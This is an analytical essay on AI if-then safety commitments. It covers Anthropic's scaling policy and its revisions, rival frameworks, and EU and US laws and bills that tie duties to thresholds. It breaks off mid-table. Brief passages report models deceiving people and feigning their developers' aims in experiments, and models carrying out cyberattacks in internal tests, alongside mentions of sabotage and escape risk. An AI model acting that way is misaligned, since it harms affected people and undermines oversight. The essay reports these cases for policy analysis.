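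He has an obvious interest in the policy's reputation, and nobody can know what Anthropic would have done without it. But his account is specific and includes criticism of the policy. He thinks the security commitment drew attention to a few prominent measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's network, perhaps at the expense of many duller improvements. Staff also disagreed about whether ASL-3 security had to stop a technically skilled employee from stealing a model. In the same month that it activated the safeguards, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to cover. It reasoned that a novice trying to build a weapon was more likely to use a jailbreak than a stolen model. That is plausible, but the timing shows how easily a company can adjust a requirement as the deadline arrives.

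The safeguards also had a large gap. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the classifiers were off for 11 months in exchanges with contractors. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the danger was probably much lower than one might assume from the number of chats. Still, the response to a trigger can be incomplete for most of a year even when the trigger fires on time. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in a risk report of August 2026.

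Within months of Anthropic publishing its framework, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar ones. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic, some of which also adopted classifiers against biological weapons. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later began to require such frameworks from frontier developers. Karnofsky observes that politicians find it much easier to require what companies already do than what none of them has tried. This helps explain why the laws require companies to publish a framework but not to commit to pausing.

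### The clauses about rivals

The three leading companies' frameworks looked alike in 2024 but differed in how firmly they tied a capability to a response. All three have also said publicly that their safeguards may depend on what competitors do.

| Company | Trigger in 2024 | Response in 2024 | Exception for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A capability that calls for the next ASL | The safeguards of that level, or a pause | From October 2024, may lower safeguards if a rival is about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones |
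| OpenAI | A "high" or "critical" rating in one of four risk categories | No deployment while the risk is still "high" after safeguards, and no further development while it is "critical" | From April 2025, may adjust safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them |
| Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level" | Safeguards chosen case by case, with a hold on development or deployment as one option | From 2025, adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures |

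OpenAI attached conditions to its exception when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. To use the exception, it must confirm that the rival's system has changed the risk, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's wording is looser. It presents its measures largely as industry-wide recommendations that are less valuable if only some developers follow them.

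A reasonable argument for such clauses is that one company's refusal to offer a model that can coach a novice through making a weapon protects few people if a rival already offers one to everyone. The argument is weaker for risks that add up across companies, such as a company losing control of its own system, because each careless developer adds another chance of disaster. The clauses can also weaken one another. If each of three companies will relax its safeguards when either of the others does, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. Holding each company to OpenAI's condition of staying somewhat stricter than the rival would only slow this decline.

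### Near the threshold, but not clearly past it

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a public event, after which it would install its safeguards, show governments the evidence, and persuade them to require the same safeguards of every AI company. By its own assessment, this mostly did not happen, and the first reason was that nobody could tell when a model had crossed a threshold.

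Anthropic calls the problem a "zone of ambiguity" and gives biology as an example. Its models began to pass most of the quick tests it could run, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not show that the risk was high, for the reasons that led Karnofsky to propose harder ones. Anthropic therefore supported a large trial in a working laboratory, roughly the kind he had recommended. The results were also ambiguous, and by the time the study ended, the company had more powerful models than the one tested.

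Anthropic thus activated the safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, because it could not rule the danger out. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to convince the world.

Anthropic had tied two responses to the same family of thresholds: a fairly minor filter on biology questions and a disruptive halt to development. The evidence was good enough to justify the filter but not the halt, as the arithmetic of false alarms would predict.

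Anthropic had also been changing how it decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. The first version of its policy specified tests in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to argue, from all the evidence, that a model was still far enough from the threshold. It said that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one, and that fixed tests could miss new risks. The change rightly put the burden of proof on the company, but readers could no longer tell from a test score whether the safeguards were due.

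Anthropic also broke smaller rules and then loosened some of them. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the first year. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out standard techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, and the tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the precise margin. Its reasons were sensible, since rushed testing had lowered quality and nobody knew how to calculate the margin. But Anthropic judged the seriousness of its own breaches and rewrote the rules without outside involvement.

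Finally, governments did not respond as Anthropic had hoped. The company writes that policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that action on safety does not happen "organically" as AI crosses thresholds. This matters for the higher levels because Anthropic never expected to reach them alone. Anthropic cites a RAND study on protecting model parameters, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

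### The incentive not to declare

Ambiguity matters more when the people interpreting the evidence have a stake in the answer, and at Anthropic they had a very large one. Under the old policy, people generally understood that the next thresholds for weapons and for AI research would require protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that within two years except pausing or slowing down almost as much. Declaring a threshold crossed would have badly damaged the company, and he expected little public benefit from it. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the capability or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments, but he wanted the pressure removed.

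A simple calculation shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose a company cares only about money and thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model has crossed a threshold. If it declares the threshold crossed, it must pause, which costs $10 billion. If it says nothing and the model has crossed, there is a 10% chance that outsiders will prove it, which would cost the company $20 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. Silence therefore costs an average of 0.5 × 0.1 × $20 billion, or $1 billion, so the company will declare the threshold crossed only if the pause costs less than that. Even if outsiders were certain to discover the truth, silence would cost $10 billion on average, the same as the pause.

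These figures are invented, but the pattern resembles what happened. Anthropic activated the manageable safeguards on uncertain evidence, and it never declared that it had crossed a threshold that would have led to a pause. The calculation also shows why a harsher response can make a trigger less reliable, since a company then has more to lose from an honest declaration and a dishonest one is no easier to detect.

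The threshold that came closest to being crossed was AI R&D-4, defined as a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later the new policy removed the threshold.

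That looks bad, and critics understandably suspect that Anthropic moved the threshold because it was about to cross it. But Anthropic still did much of the work that declaring the threshold crossed would have required, so it mainly avoided the declaration itself. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required a written case that the company had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own aims. Anthropic had already promised to write reports on sabotage risk for its strongest new models, whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the day of the announcement.

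### What replaced the pause

Karnofsky led the rewriting of the policy, and version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list includes keeping safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3. The second contains the more demanding measures, such as security that would stop most state-backed thieves, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to those on its own.

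Anthropic has replaced the old promise with two kinds of document. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, it sets nonbinding public goals and grades its own progress on them. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, it assesses the danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it decided to proceed. If it goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar dangers anyway, it has to say so, and its board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

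The latest version that Anthropic lists in its changelog, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
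- If it has strong evidence that every rival at that level can make such an argument, it will match their safety and delay if it has to.
- If a rival adopts a clearly better safeguard at a comparable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these promises covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic describes that situation as likely when it explains why it changed the policy, yet in such a race it is free to pause but has not committed to it. The company repeated this reasoning in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that it supported a pause only if several well-resourced companies in several countries stopped under the same conditions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, it argued that a company that paused alone would mostly hand the lead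 to whoever kept going.

Early results from the Roadmap are better than a sceptic might have expected. One goal was for Anthropic to have an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people to report weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Another goal, which it met by April, was merely to launch some ambitious security projects. A company that chooses its own goals will choose some that it can reach, and Karnofsky defends this by comparing it to a runner who goes faster trying for a personal best than trying for a world record.

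### A threshold crossed in November 2026

The new policy soon faced a test. Its most important threshold concerns automated research, and Anthropic has redrawn that line repeatedly.

| Date | Anthropic's line for autonomy and AI research |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | A model that can replicate itself and adapt without human help |
| October 2024 | Replication only prompts more tests; a new threshold covers AI that significantly advances AI development |
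| March 2025 | Two thresholds: automating an entry-level researcher, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| February 2026 | One threshold: AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | The doubling refers to progress in capabilities, not to researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Steady or slowing progress does not count, even if it would be far slower without AI |

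Under the July wording, Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that it observes or expects capabilities to advance at twice the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation, with further acceleration likely. In the policy's example, developers normally increase effective compute ninefold in a year, through a threefold increase in hardware and a threefold improvement in methods. Doubling the rate would fit two years of that progress into one, an 81-fold increase.

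On 10 November 2026, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned public share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared this filing with two earlier versions. In the first, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, it added that this had already happened. The day before the 10 November filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

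METR reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's August report and calculated from the company's figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. On the ninefold baseline, that is about a 76-fold increase in a year instead of an 81-fold one, a difference no one can reliably measure. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

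Under the old policy, such a finding would have implied a pause or a drastic slowdown unless Anthropic invoked its exception. Under the new one, the company plans to keep detailed records of its AI development and search them for signs of sabotage, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour systematically, and report the results. It had already finished one planned item, the improved search for jailbreaks, a month before the declaration. The new policy also requires outside review of a Risk Report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold. Because Anthropic based its finding on expected models, it isn't clear that this duty has begun.

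Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest once honesty had less serious consequences. The declaration fits his prediction, since Anthropic reported crossing its highest threshold nine months after it removed the most severe consequence in its policy. Anthropic may also have had a different motive, because a company that sells shares has strong legal reasons to disclose risks to investors. Those reasons would have existed under either policy.

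Anthropic has come to favour going more slowly. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its models so that risk prevention can keep up. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, but proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full self-improvement. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei had also disclosed a delay in training. So the company can hold back without a rule that compels it to. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but this leaves the decision to the company's judgement, whereas a trigger would have tied it to evidence.

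### Broken promise or overdue candour?

Critics think Anthropic broke a promise. For more than two years the company described its policy as a commitment, and some critics recall employees telling them that it would bind the company even if it was later tempted to back out. People decided whether to trust Anthropic, and in some cases whether to work there, partly on that understanding. They expected Anthropic to revise the tests and safeguards, but not to remove the commitment to pause, which gave the tests their purpose. In the critics' view, a promise doesn't restrain a company that can cancel it whenever it becomes burdensome.

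Karnofsky accepts part of the charge. He writes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and that he would have designed a far less ambitious policy had he known how people would read it. He denies that a voluntary pause was ever a core aim. He says the purpose was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that laws could later require, and build agreement about the risks. He thinks that in the current political climate, a company pausing alone would look alarmist and would help its rivals raise money and recruit staff.

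Karnofsky's 2024 primer gives the critics some support, because it included delay in its definition of an if-then commitment. But METR's original 2023 proposal already had an escape clause for companies whose competitors rushed ahead, on the condition that a company using it should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its development was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this language was too strong, because a company will usually stop being able to show that risks are low long before it can show that they are high.

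Williams and Freund began with a negative view but changed their minds. They describe three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its own contribution to the danger was small. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third option, partly because they never thought a pause was likely. They also value the Risk Reports, because no other frontier company explains its decisions about internal models in such a structured way.

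They have substantial reservations. They think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because an unfavourable Risk Report won't cause the scandal that breaking a pause commitment would have. Other companies could copy the weaker promise without copying the reports. Anthropic still sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. They argue that if the real obstacle is that acting alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic should campaign harder for rules that bind everyone. Several months after this criticism, Amodei made proposals for legislation that partly address it.

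Candour seems better than a commitment the company won't honour, especially for a government that might have relied on it. That supports the 2026 revision but doesn't excuse the 2023 wording. For years Anthropic got credit for a stronger promise than it was prepared to keep. This also harms others, because fewer people will believe the next company that announces a binding commitment.

### Have we already crossed the lines of 2020?

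Some advocates of a pause go further and propose "retroactive if-then commitments." They would work out which triggers a careful person would have set in 2020, check whether AI has since crossed them, and, if it has, do what that person would have demanded. One such trigger might have been AI that deceives people or pretends to share its developers' aims, and models have done both in experiments. The advocates conclude that companies should pause until safety researchers agree on which safeguards are needed and the companies have put them in place.

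Events that would have alarmed a reader in 2020 are easy to find. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in June that three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. In August it raised its rating for the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing such incidents. People do get used to things they would once have treated as emergencies, and the argument helps protect against that.

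The proposal has two weaknesses as a rule for action. Someone writing a trigger today already knows which lines AI has crossed, so they can choose those and leave out the rest. The proposed response also has no workable condition for ending, because safety researchers may never agree on what would be enough to end it.

Some of the old thresholds were probably in the wrong place. In 2023, Anthropic treated a model's ability to replicate itself as a reason for stricter safeguards. A year later, it decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards, and it made the threshold a prompt for further tests instead. It had set the original threshold partly as a stopgap while it worked out what the threats were. Holding the company to that threshold would have wasted effort if it had learned something, but the retroactive argument is right if it had merely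 grown comfortable.

An outsider can hardly tell these apart by reading the policy, since both produce a higher threshold and a reasonable explanation. It would be easier if the first version had recorded what harm the company expected once a model crossed the threshold, and how soon. A company that wanted to raise the threshold would then have to show why the harm had not occurred, and that the same reason would hold for stronger models.

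## Which laws and bills tie duties to a threshold?

Anthropic could change its thresholds because nobody else had a say in them. If a statute sets the threshold, the company can't change it, and someone in government has to keep it up to date. The duties attached to the threshold also matter, since a developer that crosses it may have to publish documents, test its model, or wait for permission. Most of the American laws so far mainly require documents.

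### Who may move the line

Legislators can write both a threshold and the duties it triggers into statute. California did this in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53), which applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Any developer can look up the figure, and no official can waive it for a favoured company. However, the figure stays the same until the legislature votes to change it. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether the definitions still fit, but the legislature can ignore the advice.

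A statute can instead set a starting figure and let an agency adjust it. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would at first have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, and would have let a state agency set a new compute figure from 2027. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a similar power. An agency can usually act faster than a legislature and has more technical staff.

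Some rules leave thresholds out of their own text. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the amount of compute to a presidential decree, which set it at 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 relies on a classified benchmark, so the public cannot see the threshold. SB 53 uses its 10²⁶ figure only to determine which models it covers. Some of its most important thresholds, those that mark a dangerous capability, are in safety frameworks that the developers write themselves.

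American laws have long included provisions that take effect only when a specified event occurs. In 1890 Congress told the president to suspend duty-free imports of sugar, coffee and a few other goods from countries whose own tariffs he found unfair. The Supreme Court upheld this law in *Field v. Clark* (1892), reasoning that Congress had made the law and the president only had to determine whether the event it named had occurred. A statute that precisely defines its threshold fits this reasoning better than one that directs an agency to act when AI becomes too dangerous.

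### Statutes that adapt by themselves

Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, wants legislators to use such conditions much more widely. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, an essay for the digest of the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, he proposes that they pass laws now for several possible futures, with later events determining which ones take effect. He would combine triggers with sliding scales, where a duty grows gradually with the indicator, and decision trees, where different outcomes lead to different rules.

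His main example is employment. If AI destroyed jobs, a law passed in advance would bring in extra unemployment benefits, higher taxes on the rich or a universal wage. If jobs grew, another branch of the law would improve sick leave and cut corporate subsidies. He also applies the idea to AI models. As models became more capable, the law could progressively ban developers from training them on research about human weaknesses, such as herd behaviour, that would help the models manipulate people. Alternatively, a single hard trigger could ban all such data once a model reached a set benchmark.

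Skladany thinks this would let politicians act before problems grow, make them consider more than one future, and let companies know which rules to expect. He considers the companies' if-then commitments a promising start but insufficient, because they do not bind every developer, carry no penalties, and let a private firm decide how much safety is enough.

Sliding scales give developers less reason to stop just short of a threshold. Suppose the law requires a 50-day audit of any model above 10²⁶ FLOP and none below. A developer planning a run of 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP can avoid all 50 days by cutting its training by 1%. If the audit instead takes five days for every 10²⁵ FLOP, the same cut saves half a day. Sliding scales work for audits, fees and reporting, but not for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to allow a model's release.

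Decision trees are harder to write than the essay suggests. Ten yes-or-no questions produce up to 1,024 combinations, and legislators would have to bargain over what each important one should trigger. They would also have to decide whether the cause of an event matters. Unemployment, for example, can rise because of AI or because of interest rates. A benefits law can use the unemployment rate alone, since people who lose their jobs need benefits whatever the cause. But a law that restricts AI when unemployment rises would need proof that AI was responsible, and economists might argue about that for years.

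Skladany names few indicators and almost no numbers, so his essay is a case for a style of legislation rather than a draft law. He also says that companies can plan around an adaptive law and reassures legislators that they can amend it whenever they like. These selling points are in some tension, because companies can plan around the law only if legislators mostly leave it alone.

### The European Union's two steps

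The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets stricter rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has what the Act calls high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold, has them.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may accept or reject the argument. Otherwise the developer has to

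- evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would,
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it finds,
- report serious incidents, and
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and tampering.

Crossing the threshold therefore triggers testing as well as paperwork, without any official having to decide that the model is dangerous. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice from July 2025, which closely resembles the companies' own if-then commitments. Signatories define tiers of risk in advance and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before they proceed. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused.

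The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure and add other indicators through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, when better algorithms or hardware make the figure obsolete. The European Parliament and the member states' Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three, so a new figure might not apply for six months.

The Commission can also place an individual model in the strict class even if it falls below the compute line, based on criteria such as its size, benchmark results and number of users. This power could matter for models like DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the earlier rule of thumb gives a training compute of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's line. Yet a few weeks after its release, DeepSeek's models were among the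 most discussed in the world.

A scientific panel of independent experts may send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the strict class. The panel must give its reasons. The Commission informs the board of member states and may then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model itself.

At the end of this process, the Commission may require a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". It may also order the developer to reduce a risk, but only if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The Act doesn't expressly attach that condition to a recall, which is odd because a recall is harsher. A developer that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

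Only the first half of the European system is a trigger as defined here. Compute above 10²⁵ FLOP leads almost automatically to testing, but no restriction automatically follows from the results. The panel may alert the Commission, which may investigate and may then act. These steps protect developers from false alarms, but they also give a developer with political connections several chances to stop the process.

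There is little experience to judge it by. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, so by December 2026 those powers had been in force for only four months. Parts of the Act that concern other AI systems have been delayed, as the next section explains.

### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and two other large states have copied most of it. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act into line with California's.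 They also removed the original bill's strongest limit on releases, a ban on releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed a similar law on 7 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

All three laws use two thresholds. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. If it also has annual revenue above $500 million, it becomes a large frontier developer and most of the duties apply. A startup with a very powerful model can therefore avoid most of the duties. The laws don't cover a company whose models all stay below 10²⁶ operations, however high its revenue.

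The laws are meant for catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the common definition as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a serious crime such as a cyberattack without supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

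A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and handles such risks. It must also publish a transparency report before it releases a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
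| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Agency in charge | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

In California and New York, a company that crosses the threshold must complete paperwork. Illinois also requires outsiders to check whether the company has complied. None of the three laws lets an agency stop a release.

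The penalties are also small for companies of this size. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the top fine in Illinois for a repeated violation would be 0.006% of that revenue. The European maximum would be about $1.5 billion, or 3%. The American laws probably work more through embarrassment and the risk of lawsuits than through fines.

The frameworks are still legally binding. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. If the framework commits the developer to a certain safeguard for models with a certain capability, the developer breaks the law by leaving the safeguard out. The states have thus made if-then commitments enforceable while letting developers choose the capabilities and the safeguards.

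A company can still rewrite its framework. In California, a large developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's consent. A company that had promised a pause could remove that promise, much as Anthropic did with its own policy in February 2026, as long as it did so before the pause was due. The laws would only have prevented a company from doing this secretly.

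Supporters see this as a sensible first stage. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by Ziosi, Singer and others, explains that SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later policy will need. Companies know most about their models, so the state trusts them to design the safeguards and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on safety frameworks, even though governments are otherwise much less keen to regulate AI than they were.

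I find the argument convincing for the first stage, but it has no second one.

In the three laws, the threshold of 10²⁶ operations determines which companies have duties. Those duties don't tighten when a model reaches 10²⁸ operations or when a developer reports a near-disaster, so any tightening would require new legislation. Ziosi and coauthors acknowledge that more should follow SB 53. They want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, make sure serious incidents are reported to the state, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

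On 18 November 2026, California released recommendations for mandatory safety standards. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, from the risk-management website Bureau of AI, summarises them as baseline standards set by the state and a way to shut systems down in an emergency. This would be a large change, because the state rather than the company would decide how much safety is enough. Bureau of AI objects that the proposals don't define what evidence would justify a shutdown. The legislature would have to turn the recommendations into law.

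Each state law also lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard instead, if the state has designated that standard as substantially equivalent. Illinois accepts only a federal standard with audits at least as rigorous as its own.

### The executive order of June 2026

No US federal statute ties AI duties to a threshold. The closest thing to a federal threshold is in an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, after his administration had spent months mostly trying to prevent AI regulation. It concerns only the use of AI for cyberattacks.

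The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and that Trump declined to sign it because he worried about stifling innovation. The final order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

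This scheme is unusual in combining a better indicator than the state laws use with a weaker response. It measures a dangerous ability directly instead of inferring it from compute, but crossing the threshold triggers only a request for testing, which the developer may refuse. The government also needs some access to a model to determine whether it is covered, so the scheme depends on the developer's cooperation from the start. This is less of an obstacle because major developers already have voluntary testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department.

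Because the threshold is secret, developers also can't plan around it, and the government can change it without telling the public. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The section on capture discusses criticism of this arrangement.

A voluntary scheme can become mandatory in practice. In June, Davis Wright Tremaine wondered whether officials would use the review period to extract concessions. By December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already did. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety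 auditors. If their description is right, American developers now need something close to a licence, and no statute says when the government must grant it.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three proposals that would give the government firmer powers, but none has become law. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she first introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte in July 2026. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and have since released a discussion draft.

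All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have somebody evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues compare them, and the main differences are these:

| Bill | What sets the response off | Response | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | A finding that a model is dangerous | The government may block the model, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
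| MONITOR Act | A developer's wish to release an advanced model | No release without approval | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Deployment of a model, inside the company or outside it | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary may block it | Government evaluators inside the companies |

Each bill would introduce testing and a power to stop a model's release, which no American law does today. But none relies purely on a threshold, because an official makes the final decision on whether a model is too dangerous.

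The FRONTIER Act has changed the most since it was first drafted. It grew out of a nearly 300-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which covered developers with revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft also counted some events as critical safety incidents before anyone was harmed, so regulators would have learned of more near misses than they do under the state laws. The July version scaled its duties to the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, as the Foundation for American Innovation noted in its favourable review. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. Jacobs calls her proposal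 "a floor – not a ceiling" in Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

The choice between a licence and a power to block matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it was in Anthropic's biology tests. The MONITOR Act would keep such a model unreleased until the regulator was satisfied, while the FRONTIER Act would let it go on sale unless the regulator could make a case against it. Since ambiguous results seem to be common, this difference may affect more cases than the exact position of any threshold. A hedger will prefer the licence. Someone who puts resilience first will probably see the licence as the concentration of power that Narayanan and Kapoor warned about, even if it covers only a handful of companies.

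The SAFE AI Act goes furthest and is the only one that deals directly with the speed of AI research. Under the draft, CAISI could require developers to specify and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to developing them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. It requires tests before a company uses a model internally, so it covers the period in which several recent incidents occurred.

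Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, but they could miss the acceleration that people fear. Suppose CAISI limited a company to tripling its hardware in a year, the normal rate in Anthropic's example, and automated research then improved the company's methods ninefold instead of threefold. Effective compute would grow 27-fold instead of ninefold, and the company would still be within its limit. CAISI would have to restrict capabilities too, which would require the measurements that companies and researchers still argue about.

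Hashim and colleagues consider the timetable the draft's weakest point. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the act in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. Even that date is optimistic. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce their proposals. Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and only one of its sponsors is a Republican.

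## What do sunset clauses, reviews and sandboxes add?

A trigger tightens a rule only in the way its drafters chose beforehand, which doesn't help if they misunderstood the technology. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by purpose, such as healthcare, education or policing, and set duties for each. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which people could use for all of these purposes, so it didn't fit the classification. The European Parliament responded by adding a chapter on general-purpose models, with the compute threshold described in the previous section, which was fairly easy because the Act was still a draft. A trigger in the 2021 text would have tightened duties only within the old categories.

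Sunset clauses, review clauses and sandboxes can correct such mistakes because they make people reconsider the rule itself on a set date or after a trial.

| Tool | When it takes effect | If nobody acts at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An indicator crosses a threshold | The rule tightens |
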